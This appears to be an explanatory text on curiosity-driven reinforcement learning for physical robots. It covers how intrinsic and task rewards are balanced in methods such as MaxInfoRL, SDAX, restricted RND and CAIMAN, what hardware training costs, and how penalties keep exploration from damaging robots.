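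People watching videos can discover unexpected behaviour, but they can also mistake accidents for purposeful actions. A team could watch half of its runs, define a score to measure each behaviour it thinks it has seen, and apply those scores to the other half. A backward leap that appears in several of the unwatched runs, and not in robots trained with a constant reward, would be much harder to dismiss as an accident than one seen in a video.

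## From exploration to useful tasks on physical robots

A robot that lifts cubes out of curiosity is not yet useful, because nobody can rely on it to lift the right cube or to stop exploring afterwards. Engineers who want a particular result therefore have to balance its curiosity against a task reward. If they get the balance wrong, the robot either never discovers the task or keeps exploring instead of finishing it. On a physical robot, each trial also takes time and wears out parts.

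### When wandering pays better than finishing

Suppose a robot has 200 time steps to open a door. Opening it earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and a practised robot can do it in 50 steps. Whatever the robot does, it also earns an average intrinsic reward of 0.1 per step, multiplied by a weight $\eta$. Without discounting, the total reward is $10 + 5\eta$ for opening the door in 50 steps and $20\eta$ for wandering until time runs out.

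| Intrinsic reward per step | Weight $\eta$ | Open the door | Wander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.01, after long practice | 1 | 10.5 | 2 |

Wandering yields more reward than finishing the task once the weight on the intrinsic reward exceeds two thirds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to about 1.3 because most of the reward for wandering comes late. The last row shows that a robot with too large a weight may still finish once its surroundings have become familiar. If the intrinsic reward never fades, the robot has no incentive to finish.

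A small weight on the curiosity bonus can cause trouble early in training. Before the first success, the task reward is zero whatever the robot does, so even a tiny bonus can guide it if nothing else affects the reward. But most physical robots are also penalized for effort, and if that penalty outweighs the bonus, the best policy is to stand still.

### Ways to balance the two rewards

The simplest remedy is to reduce the bonus's weight on a fixed schedule, but the designer then has to guess when the robot will discover the task. If the bonus fades too early, the robot must again rely on chance to succeed.

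A program can also keep the task reward and the intrinsic reward separate. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with a value function for each. At each step the robot usually takes the best action for the task, but with probability $\epsilon$ it takes the best action for exploring. The intrinsic reward can't distort the robot's estimate of what the task is worth, and off-policy learning lets both value functions use all the data. However, this doubles what has to be trained, and the designer still has to choose $\epsilon$.

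In pretraining, the robot first explores without a task and then trains on the task reward alone, possibly with the help of policies saved during exploration. This works well if the robot explores for long enough, but it may never discover what it missed. Sukhija and colleagues point out that a fixed exploration phase is inadequate even in very simple problems. A robot that stops exploring too soon can settle on a worse action, and its losses then grow in proportion to the number of trials.

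Their main method, MaxInfoRL, adjusts the weight automatically. It measures how much an action would teach the robot by the disagreement between several world models:

$$I(s,a) = \sum_j \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_j^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the models' predictions for reading $j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the sensor noise. The models also predict the task reward, which counts as one more reading. If the noise variance is 0.01, the barely tried push in the earlier example, with a disagreement of 0.09, scores 2.30, and the practised elbow, with a disagreement of 0.0001, scores 0.01.

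The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha_1 \log \pi(a \mid s) + \alpha_2\, I(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $Q$ is the value of the action, the middle term rewards varied commands, and $\alpha_2$ is the weight on information. To set $\alpha_2$, the program keeps a second copy of the policy that changes more slowly. If the current policy chooses less informative actions than the slow copy, $\alpha_2$ rises, and if it chooses more informative ones, $\alpha_2$ falls. No one has to specify how much information is enough. The standard is only relative, however, so it drops as the policy settles down and the slow copy follows.

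Sukhija and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks with an added penalty for large commands. The standard algorithm SAC did poorly with the penalty, especially on a balancing pole and a walker. Earlier work had found that agents that explore without direction tend to end up doing nothing on such tasks. Adding a normalised intrinsic reward with a fixed weight also worked badly. EIPO, an older automatic method that requires the policy to do at least as well as one trained on the task alone, did badly too. Its weight on the intrinsic reward quickly fell to zero, and exploration stopped.

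Agents that spent the first quarter of their steps exploring did better, after the team had tuned the length of that phase by hand, and MaxInfoRL did best. It also beat SAC at making a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid walk and run, though it was slightly slower to learn to stand, which needs little exploration. All of the tasks were simulated, with five seeds per task. Training several world models takes extra computation.

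### Trying out skills on an obstacle course

Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, use skills as a way of exploring. Their method, SDAX, gives a four-legged robot a skill code in every episode and the reward

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r^{\text{div}},$$

where $r^{\text{div}}$ is METRA's reward for travelling along the code's direction on a learned map. Different codes make the robot approach an obstacle in different ways. If one of them works, the task reward strengthens it, and the shared policy network passes the solution on to the other codes.

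The program learns $\lambda$ from the task reward alone, by comparing how each reward would change the policy. Suppose the policy had only two adjustable numbers. If the task reward would change them by (2, 1) and the diversity reward by (1, −1), multiplying the matching changes and adding the results gives 2 − 1 = 1. The positive sum means the two changes are broadly in the same direction, so $\lambda$ rises. If the diversity reward would change them by (−1, 1), the sum is −1 and $\lambda$ falls. This method works only if the task reward already varies between attempts. If every attempt earned zero, $\lambda$ would never change. Rho and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by rewarding forward speed instead of clearing an obstacle.

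In simulation, a Unitree A1 robot had to leap across 48 cm gaps, climb 25 cm platforms and crawl under bars 29 cm above the ground, with three identical obstacles in a row. The team compared SDAX against training with the task reward alone, the diversity reward alone, and the task reward plus random network distillation (RND). They also tried replacing METRA's reward with DIAYN's. Only SDAX with METRA learned all three tasks, and it learned faster than the others over five seeds. DIAYN probably did worse because its reward can be high even when skills differ only slightly.

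On the leaping task, the learned weight also beat fixed weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. It started at 10 and fell during training, which a fixed weight cannot do. This comparison used three seeds and only one task.

The skills became more alike as training went on. The table gives the share of randomly drawn codes that succeeded.

| Task | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 43% | 97% |
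| Climb | 31% | 65% |
| Crawl | 20% | 60% |

Rho and colleagues call this "positive collapse" because it saves them from searching for the right code. That is convincing for leaping, but more than a third of the codes still failed at climbing and crawling, so a careful operator would have to choose one for those tasks. The collapse also leaves SDAX with a solution to one task, without most of the variety that skill discovery usually aims for.

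A harder task was to run at a wall, jump, kick off it and land. The team rewarded the robot for following a path through the air they had drawn for its body, but didn't specify its orientation. With this reward alone, the robot followed the path to the wall and crashed into it back first, earning a total reward of about 5.0. When the team added a diversity reward for varied body orientations, the robot learned to kick off the wall and land, and earned 9.5.

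The designers chose which readings the diversity reward used: body height for climbing and crawling, forward speed for leaping, and orientation for the wall jump. They had to know roughly what the solution would involve, but they didn't need to know the movement itself.

Adding too much sensor noise during skill discovery made training unstable, because the noise made similar situations look different. Rho and colleagues therefore trained the skills with little noise at first, then for another 5,000 steps with more noise and random changes to the robot's mass, friction and motor strength. The physical robot then leaped across a 46 cm gap, climbed a 25 cm platform and crawled under a 27 cm obstacle. It also crawled on wood and on a rubber mat. A motion-capture system supplied its position and speed. The tests show that the skills can transfer to a physical robot, but not how reliably, because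 the team did not report success rates.

### Curiosity about a door

*Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks* (Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) uses a task reward that the robot almost never encounters by chance. The robot has a wheel at the end of each of its four legs. It balances on two legs and uses the other two as hands. In simulation, it received a reward of 1 for every time step in which a door stood between 86 and 120 degrees open, and 0 otherwise. Because the reward continues as long as the door stays open, the robot earns more by opening it sooner, unlike the robot in the example above.

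The intrinsic reward came from RND, but it did not receive the robot's ordinary observations. For the doors, Schwarke and colleagues restricted it to five numbers:

- the angles of the door's hinge and handle
- the speeds at which the hinge and handle turn
- the distance between the robot and the handle, capped at 2 metres so that running away earned nothing

In a second task, the robot had to take a package from a table and drop it into a bin. Curiosity was based only on the package's velocity, distance from the bin and distance from the robot's camera, with both distances capped.

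The policy received 59 numbers for a push door, 53 of which described the robot's own movement and its last commands. If RND had used all 59, it would mostly have rewarded new postures. The policy did not receive the handle's angle, because the real robot had no way to measure it. The intrinsic reward could still use that angle, since the reward is needed only during training, when a simulator can supply any reading.

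The table shows how many of the ten training runs for each task were successful. Schwarke and colleagues called a run successful if the final policy completed the task in more than 25% of trials.

| Reward added to the task reward | Push door | Pull door | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RND on all observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-designed rewards for progress | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted RND, weight 100 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
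| Restricted RND, weight 200 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Restricted RND, weight 300 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The method worked only with this restriction. The restriction also built in much of the designers' knowledge, since a reward for unfamiliar hinge angles is close to a reward for opening the door. It still specified less than the hand-designed rewards, which worked only on the easiest task. Learning remained unreliable, with at most four in ten runs succeeding on pull doors, but the best policies opened 99% of push doors and 92% of pull doors, and delivered 99% of packages.

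With a push door, the robot first learned to stand, then began to play with the handle, and then opened the door slightly while still moving the handle. After it discovered the task reward, its intrinsic reward fell and it concentrated on opening the door. Schwarke and colleagues made this possible by not dividing RND's reward by a running estimate of its spread, as Burda and colleagues had, because the division enlarges the reward again as it shrinks. The intrinsic reward still never reached zero. This caused no trouble here, and they suggest scheduling the reward's weight if it does elsewhere.

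On the physical robot, the trained policies opened a push door more than 15 times in a row and delivered more than five packages in a row. With 95% confidence, 15 successes without a failure imply a failure rate below 18%, and five imply one below 45%. The robot used printed markers to find the door, table, package and bin. The team did not test pull doors because the real robot lacked the hooks used in simulation.

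### Influence over a box

A newer method rewards control instead of novelty. In *CAIMAN* (2025), Yuan, Cheng and colleagues trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot to push a large box to a target, with a task reward only for getting it there. The program predicts where the box would end up after each of several possible next movements of the robot, which differ in speed and direction. The intrinsic reward is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prediction and the mixture of all of them. If the robot is far from the box, every prediction is the same, so the intrinsic reward is zero.

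This is the mutual information from the definition of empowerment, without the computationally intensive search for the best action frequencies. The calculation also takes less computation because the exploring policy chooses only three numbers (two speeds and a turning rate), which a walking policy trained beforehand turns into commands for the 12 joints.

The predictions combine a simple rule (a robot moving towards a nearby box pushes it along) with a network that learns to correct the rule. The table gives success rates in simulation over three seeds.

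| Intrinsic reward | No walls | One wall | Several walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being near the box | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Influence, simple rule only | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Influence, learned network only | 73% | 21% | 16% |
| Influence, rule and network together | 98% | 94% | 96% |

The last three rows use the same kind of reward, so the quality of the predictions mattered a lot. The simple rule does not account for how a wall stops the box, and the network alone learned too slowly to guide the robot early on. When the team changed the task to random targets behind one wall, a robot that kept its old network learned much faster than one that started again.

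Yuan and colleagues then ran the policy on a real Go2 without further training, although they had varied the box's mass and friction in simulation. The robot pushed a 5.5 kg box, more than a third of its own weight, and steered it around a wall. A motion-capture system tracked everything in the room.

### What learning on hardware costs

Rho, Schwarke, Yuan and their colleagues all trained in simulation, mainly to save time. Groth and colleagues trained their curious humanoid and arm for 100,000 episodes each. That many episodes take about 278 hours at 10 seconds per episode, or about 556 hours at 20 seconds.

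These figures leave out resets and repairs. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) collected about 300,000 time steps on physical robots. That is 8.3 hours of movement at ten steps per second, but the training took 20 hours including maintenance, spread over three days. At the same ratio, 100,000 episodes would take about 670 hours if each lasted 10 seconds and 1,330 hours, or eight weeks, if each lasted 20 seconds.

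Schwarke and colleagues trained a policy in one hour on a single graphics card, and Rho and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours. Much new research on curiosity is therefore done only in simulation. Zarifis and colleagues, for instance, ran ten simulated copies of their robot in parallel and did no tests on hardware.

### Learning on the machine itself

*Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (Frank, Leitner and colleagues, 2014) is an early exception. It used an iCub, a research robot about the size of a small child. A curious agent chose where the robot should move to gain the most information, while learning a world model on the real hardware. A separate control layer carried out the movements and kept them within the robot's constraints, so the agent never controlled the motors directly.

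Sharma and colleagues let their agent command the joints itself. Their robot, D'Kitty, has four legs and 12 joints, and it received no task reward. As in DIAYN, each episode has a skill code $z$, but here a network $q$ predicts the robot's next situation $s'$ from its current situation $s$ and the code. The reward compares the code in use with $L = 100$ random ones:

$$r = \log \frac{q(s' \mid s, z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)}$$

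If a step forward is ten times as likely under the current code as under an average code, the reward is 2.3. The robot therefore gets the most reward for movements that are predictable from the code and unlike those for other codes. The network predicted only the robot's position on the floor, so differences in posture added no reward.

During the first hour, D'Kitty learned to stay upright, because an episode ended when it tilted more than 25 degrees. For several hours it moved almost at random. A regular gait appeared after five or six hours, and after about 16 hours the robot could reliably walk in different directions. In 20 trials with random codes, it covered an average of 2.17 metres in 10 seconds and fell once. The team could also steer it to a target without further training by using $q$ to predict where each skill would take it.

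As the robots learned to walk, two of them sharing an area 4 metres square became more likely to collide, so the team continued with one. That robot kept running out of room even after the team enlarged the area, so they shortened the episodes from 200 steps to 60. The shorter episodes began to harm learning, and training stopped while the reward was still rising. People also had to put fallen robots back on their feet, tighten screws and replace motors.

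Pretraining in simulation can shorten this stage. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes DARS, which adjusts its rewards for differences between simulated and real physics. With DARS, a physical four-legged robot learned to balance after one hour of real practice and to move forwards and backwards after three. An ordinary pretrained policy took four hours to learn to balance and had not learned to move after six. A robot without pretraining learned neither in six hours, although D'Kitty's progress suggests that six hours may have been too short.

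Arms don't fall over, but they can spend their time moving without touching anything. In *ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023), a physical arm explores two toy kitchens using camera images. A network removes the arm from each image, and the program measures what else has changed since the start of the trial. The arm receives one reward for causing change and another when several models make different predictions about the change an action will cause. For each object, the arm made 100 to 150 attempts of 20 steps.

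Mendonca and colleagues then showed the program a picture of a goal, such as an open fridge. It found the recorded attempt that came closest to the picture, refined it with the world model and carried it out. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Exploration reward | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the whole image (LEXA) | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
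| Change outside the arm | 70% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Change and disagreement about change (ALAN) | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

LEXA, an earlier method, spent much of its time improving its predictions of the arm, which filled a large part of the image. Ignoring the arm accounts for most of the gain on the doors, but only the robot with both rewards learned to pick up the knife. In every version, an object detector placed the hand near the right object before each attempt, so the robot had much less to discover. People stepped in when something fell out of reach or the arm was in danger.

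The best-documented recent cases, from 2025, train in simulation and test on the real robot. Yin and colleagues' physical arm is an exception, but it could already grasp when it started to play. Researchers may have a stronger reason to explore on hardware with soft robots, because soft bodies are hard to simulate. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) applies active exploration to these robots.

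### Why curiosity can be violent

Falls and collisions can produce large prediction errors. Suppose D'Kitty were rewarded for prediction error, and its world model was normally off by 0.05 on each of its 43 readings. The reward, measured as summed squared error, would be 0.11 per time step. If a fall threw the predictions for the 12 joint speeds and three body angles off by 0.5, the reward for that time step would be 3.8, as much as for 35 time steps of walking. This reward would fade slowly because impacts are hard to predict. A damaged motor might even renew it, since the body would no longer move as the model had learned.

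A task reward can also encourage violent movement. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that policies trained only to maximise reward often switch between extreme commands, because the fastest movement brings the most reward.

The most direct countermeasure is to limit the motors. Sharma and colleagues found that capping motor power at about half avoided the need to replace motors. But Huang and colleagues point out that a cap has to allow the greatest force the task needs, so a robot that must hammer a nail could use the same force on everything else. A limit on the total force used would require the designer to know in advance how much the task needs.

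Ending the episode after a fall also protects the robot, but it means the robot never practices getting up, as with the curiosity-driven humanoid of Groth and colleagues.

Penalties allow more freedom. Huang and colleagues used a tendon-driven hand with 20 motors and touch sensors in its fingertips. They define an impact $m$ as the increase in force from one time step to the next, and subtract

$$\frac{m}{1 + e^{-2(m-2)}}$$

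from the reward. An increase of 1 newton costs 0.12, and one of 5 newtons costs 4.99. Pressing a block with 5 newtons is therefore expensive in a single step but costs only 0.60 if the hand builds up the force over five steps, which take a quarter of a second. The formula ignores steady pressure. Building up to 50 newtons in steps of 1 newton costs about as much as a single knock of 6 newtons, so a robot could still crush something slowly.

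The hand had to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. When trained with only the task reward and the penalty, it learned to avoid all contact because it encountered the penalty long before it discovered the reward. Adding ordinary curiosity about the next sensor readings made it explore interesting hand positions, but it still touched little and did not learn the task.

Huang and colleagues therefore based the hand's curiosity reward on the penalty. Five networks predict the size of the penalty for an action, and the hand earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. The reward is zero without contact and shrinks towards zero as the penalty grows, so the hand is rewarded mainly for exploring light touches.

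In simulation, curious hands with no task or penalty typically produced impacts of 5 to 15 newtons. When a hand had the penalty and was also curious about it, impacts stayed between 0 and 5 newtons and the hand touched the block often. It learned the task of pressing the block as quickly as a hand trained without a penalty. The team then made the block "break" at impacts above 3 newtons. A hand with only the task reward broke it a few times and then stopped trying, but the hand that was curious about the penalty learned the task. The physical hand learned both versions of the task better with this method than with any alternative, using three seeds for each.

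These were simple tasks with one block. Curiosity about contact forces gives a robot no reason to look for anything it can't feel, such as a new route across a room. The approach also requires touch sensors, and a designer has to set a limit on acceptable force. A higher limit makes the task easier to learn but allows harder impacts.

Schwarke and colleagues reduced this conflict by raising the penalties during training. In the package task, curiosity rewarded unfamiliar package speeds while a penalty discouraged high ones. They kept the penalties at a tenth of their final strength for the first half of training, when most robots discovered the task, and then raised them gradually. This is safe in a simulator, where rough early attempts damage nothing, but a physical robot needs protection from its first trial, when penalties are most likely to stop it from exploring.
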